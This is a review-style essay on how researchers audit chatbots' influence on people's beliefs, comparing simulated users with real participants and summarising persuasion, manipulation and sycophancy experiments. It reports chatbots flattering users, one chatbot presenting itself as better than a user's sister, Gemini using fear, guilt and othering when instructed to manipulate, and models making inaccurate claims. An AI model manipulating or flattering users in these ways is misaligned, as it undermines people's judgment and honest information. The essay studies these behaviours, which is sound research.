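*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten chatbots for 809 behaviours, such as encouraging a student to think independently or claiming to have feelings for the user. For each behaviour, a language model wrote scenarios, each with a persona, a reason for talking to the chatbot, a hidden goal of provoking a failure, and "anchors" that tell the simulated user what to do at particular turns. For example, an anchor might have a student mention an approaching deadline in the third message.

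Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user. At each turn it read the scenario and the conversation so far, then wrote a private plan and a message. Software removed the plan, added small typing errors and sent the message to the chatbot. After at most six turns, another model read the transcript and decided whether the behaviour had occurred.

Across 48,540 conversations, the chatbots passed 68.7% of the tests for desirable behaviour but only 53.1% of the tests for avoiding harmful behaviour. In one conversation, the simulated user played someone who felt unheard by a sister and pressed Gemini 3.7 Flash to compare itself with her. The chatbot offered "100% focus" and called itself a better outlet than a flawed human conversation. As with Meta's prompts, the transcript shows that this failure can happen but not how often, because the simulated user was trying to provoke it.

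Researchers can compare simulated users with people in two ways. They can test level fidelity, which is whether simulated users talk like people on average, for instance in how long their messages are or how often they disagree. They can also test effect fidelity, which is whether simulated users change their behaviour as much as people do when researchers change what the chatbot does.

Claims about influence depend mainly on effect fidelity, which is how closely simulated users reproduce the difference between conditions seen in real people. As in audits of feeds, an error that is equally large under both conditions cancels out when they are compared. But if people disagree far more with one chatbot than with another, a simulated user that disagrees with both at the average human rate will look realistic and still miss the difference.

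### Reactions to being contradicted

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) measured effect fidelity with WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Huang looked for replies in which the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated as their own. A simulator received the conversation up to and including that reply and wrote the user's next message, so real and simulated users reacted to the same reply. Another language model labelled each message as pushback if it doubted, disputed or rejected what the chatbot had written, or insisted on the user's position.

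Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time after both. Huang summarizes such results with the stance gap:

D = (simulated pushback after challenges − simulated pushback after endorsements) − (real pushback after challenges − real pushback after endorsements)

For GPT-6 Luna, D = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points (95% interval −17 to −8). D is zero when the simulator is as sensitive as real users to being contradicted, and negative when it is less sensitive. Huang also tried four other simulators.

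| Simulated user | Pushback after challenges | Pushback after endorsements | Real users' difference | Stance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 12.3 points | −12.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 11.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 12.0 points | +5.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 11.8 points | +8.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 11.8 points | −5.4 points |

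Sonnet 5.5 objected to half of all challenges, more than twice the human rate, yet its sensitivity was closer than GPT-6 Luna's to that of real users. An auditor who chose a simulator by its average rate of disagreement would have preferred GPT-6 Luna. The Claude results come from only 200 conversations, but both Sonnet and Opus were significantly more sensitive than GPT-6 Luna in them. The sample was too small to tell whether Haiku was also more sensitive.

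GPT-6 Luna, as a simulated user, seemed to react to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot challenged the user's view, GPT-6 Luna pushed back 21% of the time if a language model judged the chatbot's position correct and 49% if it judged the position incorrect. When the chatbot endorsed the user's view, the figures were 16% and 58%. Real users' rates differed by only about five points in each case. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot partly agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulated user explained why it was wrong, even though it was supposed to hold that opinion. A simulator like this would probably understate how well a chatbot persuades people with false claims.

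Huang tried two remedies. Showing GPT-6 Luna real replies from similar situations brought its average rate of pushback closer to the human rate, but did not make the model more sensitive to being contradicted. Telling the model to use only what the user seemed to know, and to react to whether the chatbot agreed, brought its sensitivity up to the human level. But since the prompt named the reaction Huang was measuring, the model may simply have followed the instruction.

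The size of GPT-6 Luna's stance gap is less certain than its interval suggests. After 21% of challenges, GPT-6 Luna wrote something like "I meant ...", which Huang's rules count as clarification. About half of these messages seem to insist on the original position in different words. Counting that half as pushback shrinks the gap to between −8 and −5 points, and counting all of them removes it. The labels also depend on which judge assigns them. One alternative judge found a gap in the same direction on 100 conversations, and another found almost no gap.

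The challenges and endorsements were not randomly assigned. They were selected by different procedures and differed in topic and period. Real users pushed back on 20.5% of clear challenges, but on only 8% to 10% of a random sample of 50 challenges. They were also slightly more likely to leave after a challenge, and the main comparison excludes those who left. The study is good evidence that simulators differ from one another, but weaker evidence of exactly how much each differs from people. It also measures only what users write, and someone can object but later change their mind, or stop arguing without being convinced.

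### Customers who lose interest

People sometimes end a conversation because they have decided against what the other side wants. Chen (2026) studied this in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, using 2,790 chats between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their child. Of these, 793 ended in a verified payment.

Chen took 374 of the chats, stopped each at up to three points and had Claude write the customer's next message. A language model then placed the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale that ran from resisting through exploring, engaging and considering to deciding. For customers who later paid, the simulated messages were on average 0.09 steps closer to a purchase than the real ones. For those who never paid, they were 0.40 steps closer. Among these non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages were rated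 as resisting, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages were rated as considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. In one chat, the real parent wrote "No need", while the simulated parent asked to hear more.

The error was largest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones were considering a purchase. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. An auditor comparing pitches with neutral questions would therefore find a difference of about 42 percentage points among real customers and 70 among simulated ones. The simulation exaggerates the contrast, although neither difference is the causal effect of a pitch, because the sales agent chose when to make one.

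Chen's broader conclusion, that prompting cannot solve the problem, is less convincing. When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, its average error fell from 0.24 steps to almost zero. The difference in error between non-buyers and buyers hardly changed (0.30 steps before and 0.29 after), and Chen treats this as evidence of a deeper failure. But suppose two customers have had identical chats so far and one has privately decided not to buy. A simulator given only the chat cannot tell them apart, so even one that is right on average will be too keen for one customer and too reluctant for the other. The instructed simulator shows this pattern, with average errors of +0.10 steps for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers. The difference therefore at least partly reflects missing information about the customer.

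### Participants and their simulated twins

Researchers can supply some of that information by basing each simulated user on a particular person. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which, then ranked them. GPT-4o simulated a twin of each participant, using the participant's demographic details and written descriptions of their values and of how they wanted AI to behave. The twins held their own conversations with the same four versions and ranked them too.

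As a group, the twins put the four versions in the same order as the participants did, and the estimated strengths of preference had a correlation of 0.98. That is encouraging, although a high correlation is fairly easy to get with only four chatbots. Individually, a twin chose its participant's favourite 32% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from random guessing. When GPT-4o ranked the participant's actual conversations instead of holding its own, it was right 40% of the time. The participants were not perfectly consistent either, but the favourite implied by their own ratings matched their ranking 69% of the time.

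In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants tended to prefer chatbots that flattered them and agreed too readily, and their simulated twins did so to about the same degree, which is a favourable result for audits of sycophancy. But the twins talked about different subjects from the participants, and the chatbots' order on the screen affected the twins' choices much more than the participants'. The study also measured preferences, and a person can enjoy talking to a flattering chatbot without believing it, so the results don't show whether a twin would change its mind when its participant would.

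### Why realistic answers can give the wrong effect

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from an international experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to a control group or one of 11 interventions about climate change. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and work on a task that led to tree planting, all converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Li and Ji had three small language models answer as each participant, based on the participant's background and the text of the intervention. For comparison, they made the same predictions with two ordinary regression models.

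The language models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, almost the same as the regressions' 23 to 24. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. Across countries, accuracy on individual answers was almost unrelated to accuracy on effects, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

Suppose, for example, that an intervention raises people's average belief from 50 to 52. One simulator gives averages of 40 and 42. Both are ten points too low, but the two-point effect is exactly right. Another simulator gives 51 and 50. These averages are off by only one and two points, but they show belief falling after the intervention.

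Li and Ji also tested what happens when researchers choose a prompt for its realism. The prompt that best reproduced individual answers included real answers from six similar people in the same country and experimental group, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Another prompt told the model to reason from the person's values to their beliefs and actions. It made the estimated effects more accurate in eight of the nine combinations but did not consistently improve realism, so researchers who looked only at realism might not have chosen it.

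The simulated people were also too consistent. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and work on the tree-planting task was only 0.11. In the simulations, it was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. An auditor who relied on these models would be too quick to conclude that people who change their minds also change their behavior.

These models are small and now old, and they answered a survey after reading a text rather than holding a conversation. A newer model might estimate effects better, but the study shows that an auditor can't establish this by checking whether the model's answers look human.

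*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem, which can arise even when every simulated person is believable. In an experiment with people, talking to a chatbot cannot change a participant's age or upbringing, so randomly assigned groups stay comparable. A simulated person, however, consists of a short persona and whatever the language model fills in. If the persona is "a 45-year-old teacher", the model has to invent the teacher's politics, education and temper during the conversation. The chatbot's messages can affect what the model invents, in which case the experiment compares two different populations.

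The problem can be written in the same way as the earlier split between signals and behaviour. Let Y(1) be a person's opinion after talking to chatbot 1 and Y(0) the opinion after talking to chatbot 0. Let E₁ be the average over the people whom the model invents when it talks to chatbot 1, and E₀ the average over those it invents for chatbot 0. The simulated experiment measures

E₁[Y(1)] − E₀[Y(0)] = (E₁[Y(1)] − E₁[Y(0)]) + (E₁[Y(0)] − E₀[Y(0)])

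The first bracket is the effect of switching chatbots on one population. The second is the difference between the two populations, which would exist even if neither chatbot persuaded anyone. Suppose chatbot 1 uses technical arguments for a carbon tax, and the model therefore simulates teachers who already supported the tax at 56 out of 100. Chatbot 0 uses plain language, and its simulated teachers start at 50. The measured effect is six points, although nobody has changed their mind.

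Lin and colleagues found such shifts in simulated surveys and in longer conversations. They propose detecting the shifts with negative control outcomes, which are questions whose answers the intervention cannot affect. An auditor could ask the simulated teachers where they grew up or how they voted five years ago. If the answers differ between the two chatbot groups by more than chance, the populations differ too. Matching answers are evidence of similarity only in the traits the auditor asked about. Specifying the relevant traits in the persona reduced the shifts considerably. Lin and colleagues recommend treating simulated experiments as observational studies by default.

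This problem matters less in the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues, because that audit measured the feed. When a study measures the simulated user's opinion, any change in how the model plays the persona becomes part of the result.

### Where simulations matched people

Some simulations have predicted human results well. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers, chatbots that question people for research. Each interviewed 30 people on each of three topics (weight management, Asian American identity, and AI at work), for a total of 450 participants across 15 studies. The interviewers also questioned simulated participants, each with 200 invented memories and a low, medium or high level of each of six traits, such as talkativeness and willingness to share sensitive information.

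Across the 15 pairs of studies, the average correlation between simulated and human results was 0.86 over 12 measures. This is evidence of effect fidelity, because the comparison tests whether changing the interviewer or the topic affects simulated and human results in the same way. Experts also rated the realism of the simulated participants at 3.51 out of 4 and that of the real ones at 3.34, a difference that was not significant.

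The match was closest for measures taken from the transcript, such as how many planned topics the interview covered. It was weaker for how comfortable participants felt (0.60) and how they rated the experience (0.67). Real participants often kept their discomfort to themselves and reported it afterwards, whereas simulated ones told the interviewer. Ivey and colleagues also set the simulated participants' mix of traits to match surveys of the real ones, which an auditor without such a survey could not do. The study did not measure changes in belief, and a private change of mind may be as hard to simulate as private discomfort.

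For *ConvApparel* (2026), Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot. They randomly assigned about 80% of the tasks to a helpful chatbot and the rest to one that misread requests and strayed off topic. They then built two simulators using only the conversations with the helpful chatbot. One retrieved similar human conversations as examples, and the other was a model further trained on the human messages. When tested with the unhelpful chatbot, both showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. A third simulator, given only written instructions, adapted less realistically.

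This is good evidence that human data can teach a simulator how people react to a change, at least one as obvious as a shop assistant becoming useless. It also shows that a simulator can react fairly well without passing for human, since a classifier trained to tell real from simulated conversations was right 99% of the time.

The participants had also rated their own satisfaction and frustration after each task. A language model's guesses at these ratings, based on the transcript, correlated only weakly with the participants' answers (a rank correlation of about 0.17). Human readers did no better, although their guesses were much closer to the model's than to the participants' answers. Readers can therefore agree about a user's state of mind and still be wrong, which matters for any study that infers persuasion from a transcript.

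Han, Du and colleagues (2026) make such an inference in *Ψ-Bench*. They had ten language models try to persuade simulated clients in debates, counselling sessions and everyday requests. Another model used the transcripts to score the effect on the clients on a nine-point scale. To check the simulation, they had five people write profiles of themselves and hold 50 debates with one persuading model. Simulated clients with the same profiles also debated that model. The average effect score was 4.94 with people and 4.77 with simulated clients, and the paired scores were moderately correlated (0.45).

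This is evidence that simulated clients produce roughly the right average score. But only one model did the persuading, so the check cannot show whether the ten models would rank in the same order with real people. It also did not measure belief directly, because a language model assigned the score from the text. The scoring model separated successful from unsuccessful arguments very well in debates from a Reddit forum where people mark the replies that changed their view. However, that task may be easier if people also write that they have changed their minds.

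Han and colleagues also found that giving the persuading models the client's profile raised the effect score by 18% on average, and they conclude that knowing the user matters for persuasion. But the simulated client is instructed to follow that same profile, so the persuading model is given the client's instructions. Real people don't follow a written profile, so a few lines about them might help much less in persuading them.

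For ImpactBench, ten experts from the project rated the realism of the simulated user in 86 conversations. They gave an average of 3.07 out of 4 and found 81% somewhat or very realistic. In a separate review by 19 outside experts, the majority agreed with the automated judge in 83% of the cases that several of them had assessed. These ratings support the plausibility of the conversations and the labelling of the chatbots' behaviour, but neither review compared the simulated users' reactions with those of real people in the same conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that they measure behaviour that may affect people rather than the effects themselves, and that their simulations cannot represent longer-term processes such as belief change.

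### What a simulated belief score can be used for

Suppose an auditor asks a simulated user to rate its support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot, and the rating rises by eight points. The auditor has learned how one language model, playing a particular persona, responds to another. No study described here shows that a simulated user's rating after a conversation predicts how far real people's beliefs would move. Testing that requires people and simulated users to talk to the same chatbots and answer the same questions. The closest existing evidence, from Li and Ji's survey simulations, suggests that simulated users would predict the size of effects poorly.

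The score can still help researchers decide what to test on people. Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects this way, to suggest hypotheses and screen possible designs. If a company has 20 versions of a chatbot and researchers can test only four with human participants, a simulation may help them choose. They would be wise to include negative controls and to repeat the simulation with several simulators, since Huang found large differences between them. They should also pick at least one version with a low score, because a simulator that recognizes false claims could give a low score to the version that misleads people most.

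Simulated conversations are more directly useful for finding out what a chatbot does over many turns. If a chatbot starts to flatter a user or invent evidence after the fifth objection, the transcript will show it whether or not the simulated user's rating changes. Researchers can then expose real participants to the same behaviour and measure what they believe. Calibrating simulators on the results might eventually make simulated users' ratings more informative. Google DeepMind's comparison of synthetic and human dialogues may help to show this.

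## Persuasion experiments with human participants

As in the trials of social media feeds, researchers have randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot or do something else, then compared the groups' opinions. They usually also save the conversations, so they can check whether features an auditor might notice in the transcripts predict the effect on people's beliefs.

### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

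In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both what a chatbot wrote and any change in its users' beliefs. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether British police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. About a third then read one-sided arguments on flip cards. The rest discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five exchanges, without knowing that the researchers had told it to move them towards one side. For half of these conversations, the researchers also told Gemini to use specific manipulative techniques. For the other half, they specified no techniques and told it not to deceive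 the participant or invent information.

Participants then gave their opinion again. The researchers counted a belief flip when someone started on the opposite side of the midpoint from the chatbot or cards and ended on the same side. The table shows how many of these initial opponents flipped, based on the study's published counts.

| Subject | Flip cards | Gemini given only a goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
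|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. The odds of a flip are the number of people who flipped divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is the odds for a chatbot divided by the odds for the cards. On public policy, the odds ratio was 2.10 when Gemini had instructions to manipulate (95% interval 1.64 to 2.69) and 1.83 when it had only a goal (1.43 to 2.35). The difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). With an odds ratio of 2.10, the share of people who flipped was about 1.6 times as large, not twice as large (49% compared with 31%).

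In health, the odds ratio was 1.42 with the instructions (1.11 to 1.82) and 0.79 without them (0.62 to 1.02), a significant difference. When Gemini had only a goal, it was no better than the cards at changing people's minds, and worse at strengthening the views of people who already leaned toward the view it was promoting.

The cards may explain part of this contrast. The health cards took the form of reviews by other users and were more persuasive than the cards in the other two subjects. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because its safety training made it more cautious. Because the cards also tried to persuade people, the odds ratios don't measure how much Gemini changed beliefs compared with no persuasion.

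The participants could also act on their opinions. On public policy, about 40% signed a petition supporting Gemini's position when Gemini was instructed to manipulate them and 39% when it was given only a goal, compared with 34% after the cards. About 15% in both Gemini groups donated some of their bonus to a non-profit on the same side, compared with 12% after the cards, but this difference was not significant. Indian participants were more likely than British and American ones to commit to an action on policy or health, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs.

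### Manipulative cues with people and simulated users

In the policy conversations, the researchers used a language model to check every Gemini response for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering" (attributing bad qualities to an out-group). They also had Gemini discuss policy with simulated users and labelled those responses in the same way.

| Share of responses with a manipulative cue | Real participants | Simulated users |
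|---|---|---|
| Gemini told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Gemini given only a goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemini asked to help the user decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

The rates were more than twice as high with simulated users as with real participants. An auditor who relied on the simulation would have ranked the two kinds of instruction correctly but overestimated how often real participants encountered manipulation.

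Akbulut and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. That is plausible, especially as some simulated users had instructions to resist Gemini's suggestions. But the researchers note that they could prompt Gemini to act more adversarially when no real person would read its replies. If they did, some of the gap comes from Gemini's instructions rather than from differences between real and simulated users.

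The 1.9% figure suggests that a hidden goal leads to more manipulation even without instructions to manipulate. The same figure for real participants would be useful, since most people use chatbots that are supposed to help them, but the control group in the human experiments had no chatbot.

### Why counting cues did not predict persuasion

On public policy, instructions to manipulate raised the share of responses with a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the share of opponents who flipped rose only from 46% to 49%. The published counts imply a 95% interval for this second difference of about 3 points fewer flips to 10 points more. The extra manipulation may therefore have helped somewhat, but an auditor who compared only the cue rates would probably have expected a much larger effect.

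Such an auditor would also have underestimated Gemini's influence when it was given only a goal. More than 90% of its responses contained none of the eight cues, yet it changed many more minds than the flip cards did. Most of the persuasion probably came from ordinary arguments, which Gemini could use under both sets of instructions.

Different cues may also have had different effects. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations with othering or attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them. If these cues have opposite effects, a total that combines them will predict little about whether people change their beliefs.

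These correlations are observational, because the researchers did not randomly assign individual cues. Gemini may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting its arguments, in which case the resistance led to the cue. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned those at random.

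Labelling errors could weaken the relationship too. The labelling model was right in about 95% of clear cases but agreed with human raters in only 57% of difficult ones. Users can also misread a chatbot, so even a correct label may not match what they understood. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged claims before and after reading an AI response. They moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, and in many of these cases they had misunderstood that position.

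The labelling covered only public policy, so nobody knows how much instructions to manipulate changed the number of cues in health, the subject in which they changed the number of flips.

A cue count can still be useful. Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation harmful in itself, because it bypasses a person's reasoning even when it fails to change their mind. But they point out that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if these cause significant harm or are likely to. A transcript full of cues would not be enough to prove a breach.

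### Political persuasion in Britain

Counting flips misses smaller changes of opinion, so other researchers measure how far opinions move. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

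The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, and the August 2024 version moved them by 8.6. The researchers believe that the two versions are the same size, so the difference probably comes from OpenAI's later training. Personalization, in which the researchers gave the models information about the participant, raised the average effect by only 0.4 points.

GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further in conversation than with a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

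The researchers also randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Providing many facts and a lot of evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which campaigners have long, sympathetic conversations with voters.

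Strategies that led the models to make more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with an effect about 0.3 points larger. An auditor can count such claims in a transcript, and the count seems to be a better guide to persuasion than the number of manipulative cues. But this relationship is between each strategy's average number of claims and its average effect, so it doesn't show which participants will change their minds. The strategies also differed in ways other than the number of claims.

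When models made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The errors do not seem to be what persuaded people. Llama 3.1 405B was no more persuasive when told to use fabricated information than when told to use facts. This is a weak test, however, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

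### Persuading voters before elections

Voters often hold firmer views about well-known candidates than about individual policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. According to Science in Poland, the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

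The effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Scientific American reports samples of about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, and David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that about one in ten respondents switched their voting intention. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because voters there already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris, but other differences between the elections could also explain it.

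Factual claims seem to have mattered here too, since the chatbots in Canada and Poland became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from making such claims. The claims were not always true. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that the models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when told to remain truthful. Fact-checking the transcripts can reveal such a bias, but measuring its effect on voters would require comparing accurate and inaccurate versions of the same argument.

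### Removing the facts from conversations about conspiracies

Earlier experiments found that talking to an AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. They recruited Americans online and kept 2,193 who described a conspiracy theory they believed. The AI condensed each person's theory into one statement, and the participant rated how true it was from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows the results for the main versions of the conversation in the first experiment.

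| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard: the AI argues against the theory with evidence | 10.9 points |
| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| The AI gives much shorter replies | 13.8 points |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
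| The AI may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the version without evidence differed clearly from the standard one. Its effect was 7.2 points smaller after adjustment for initial belief (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4). The experiment's samples were only large enough to reliably detect differences of at least six or seven points, so the other changes may have had smaller effects.

In a second experiment, participants' belief in their own theory fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation but by only 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated subject. A single message responding to the participant's theory lowered belief by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not depend on a back-and-forth conversation.

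The first experiment supports a causal claim about evidence and reasoning together, but not about facts alone. Without evidence, the AI also stopped citing sources and used more stories and emotional appeals. In most conversations, it asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Belief also fell further when the AI's first message contained more factual rebuttals, but this is a correlation.

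The number of claims may matter less here than in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments. The shorter replies contained about 8.5 fewer claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points per claim should have reduced the effect by about 2.5 points. Instead, the estimated effect was 2.7 points larger than in the standard conversation, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. A few well-chosen facts may be enough when someone has already explained why they believe a theory.

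The most important result for auditors may be that a chatbot told to inform can change beliefs as much as one told to persuade. An audit that searches transcripts for manipulation or an obvious sales pitch would not flag a calm list of relevant facts, even though it can be highly persuasive. In this experiment the influence was mostly benign, because the facts helped people reject poorly supported theories.

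### Testing an audited behaviour on people

In most of these experiments, researchers instructed a chatbot to persuade people and measured the result. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead started with an audit in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They sent 11 language models more than 11,000 descriptions of personal problems and questionable behaviour. The models affirmed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did.

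One part of the audit used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with these writers 51% of the time. The models had to answer these posts with only a verdict (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). For the other prompts, the researchers excluded responses that took no clear position, which left a median of 885 responses per model to the 3,027 general requests for advice. The audit is good evidence that the models side with users too readily when they take sides, but it doesn't show how often ordinary conversations include such a judgment.

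The researchers then tested the behaviour in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a response that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. They checked that the supportive version affirmed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do.

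After the live conversation, participants who used the supportive version felt 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26). Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower (0.22 to 0.75). The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes. Participants still rated the supportive version higher and were more inclined to use it again.

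Because the researchers matched the experimental chatbot to the audited ones, they have evidence both that chatbots flatter users without special instructions and that a similar amount of flattery changes people's judgment. The audit alone could not rule out that people ignore flattery from a chatbot, and the experiments alone could not show whether any real chatbot flatters people that much.

The pair still doesn't measure exposure, meaning how many people ask chatbots about their conflicts and how often the answers flatter them. Wang, Baumann and colleagues found that the sycophancy users encounter on a website can differ from what an auditor measures through a developer interface.

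The experiment also can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Participants in the comparison group talked to a chatbot that treated their actions as unjustified, and no group talked to a neutral chatbot or went without one. Suppose people would otherwise rate themselves at 4.5, flattery raises this to 5, and criticism lowers it to 4. The difference is one point, but flattery accounts for only half of it. A company that made its chatbot less sycophantic would probably aim for balanced answers, not constant criticism, so users' judgment could change less than it did in this experiment.

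### Limits of paid online experiments

Researchers instructed most of the chatbots in these experiments to change someone's mind, so the results are most relevant to campaigns, advertisers or companies that might give a chatbot that goal. They are weaker evidence about how an ordinary chatbot influences someone who asks it to explain a tax proposal. The study by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to ordinary use, as does the version of the conspiracy conversation in which the AI only had to inform people.

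The researchers also paid participants and often required a minimum amount of attention. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges with Gemini. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) required participants to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues required only two exchanges, but their participants averaged seven, which took about nine minutes. People in a paid survey will therefore talk about politics for longer than they have to, but they may not start the same conversation at home, and the researchers themselves doubt that many people would keep one up.

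The average effect of AI conversations depends as much on who leaves early as on how many people do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the model's position. If those people are also the quickest to close an unwelcome chat, the average effect in everyday use could be much smaller. There is a hint of this problem in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, where 5.1% of people assigned to the standard conversation dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 0.8% of those who received a single message. *Just the Facts* reports similar results when everyone who dropped out is assumed not to have changed their beliefs.

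Participants also had little chance to consult other sources. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, they could not leave the browser window, because a search would have revealed that the non-profits were invented. A real voter could check a claim, ask a friend or hear from the other side, and any of these might weaken the effect. Later experiments have made the actions more realistic. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used real British petitions, but the AI still had instructions to persuade people to sign.

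A single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot may also be a poor guide to the influence of one that people use every day. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a series of science and logic questions with an AI. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one only 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one. People rarely get such feedback on political arguments, so experience alone may not teach them to distrust a misleading chatbot. The study covered only five short conversations, so it cannot show whether trust grows over months of use.

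These experiments followed participants briefly or not at all. Akbulut et al. and Cheng et al. measured the outcome in the same session. The political experiments followed some participants for a month or slightly longer, and an earlier conspiracy experiment found that the effect lasted two months. Nobody in these studies had the same chatbot available throughout that time to return to or ignore as they wished. Studying that kind of use would require a trial lasting weeks.

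## Records and trials of everyday chatbot use

The importance of a trial's findings about chatbots and belief depends on how often people raise politics, health or personal decisions with a chatbot without being prompted by a researcher. Records of real conversations are the best evidence of how often they do, but AI companies hold the largest collections.

### Politics in public chat records

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat*, a public collection of chats, by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations recorded and released. The first version contained a million conversations, and later ones are larger. Huang tested simulated users on this collection. The people who contributed chats are not a random sample of ChatGPT users. They had to find the service on Hugging Face, a website for AI developers, and they had good reason to ask embarrassing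 medical questions elsewhere, since their chats would be made public.

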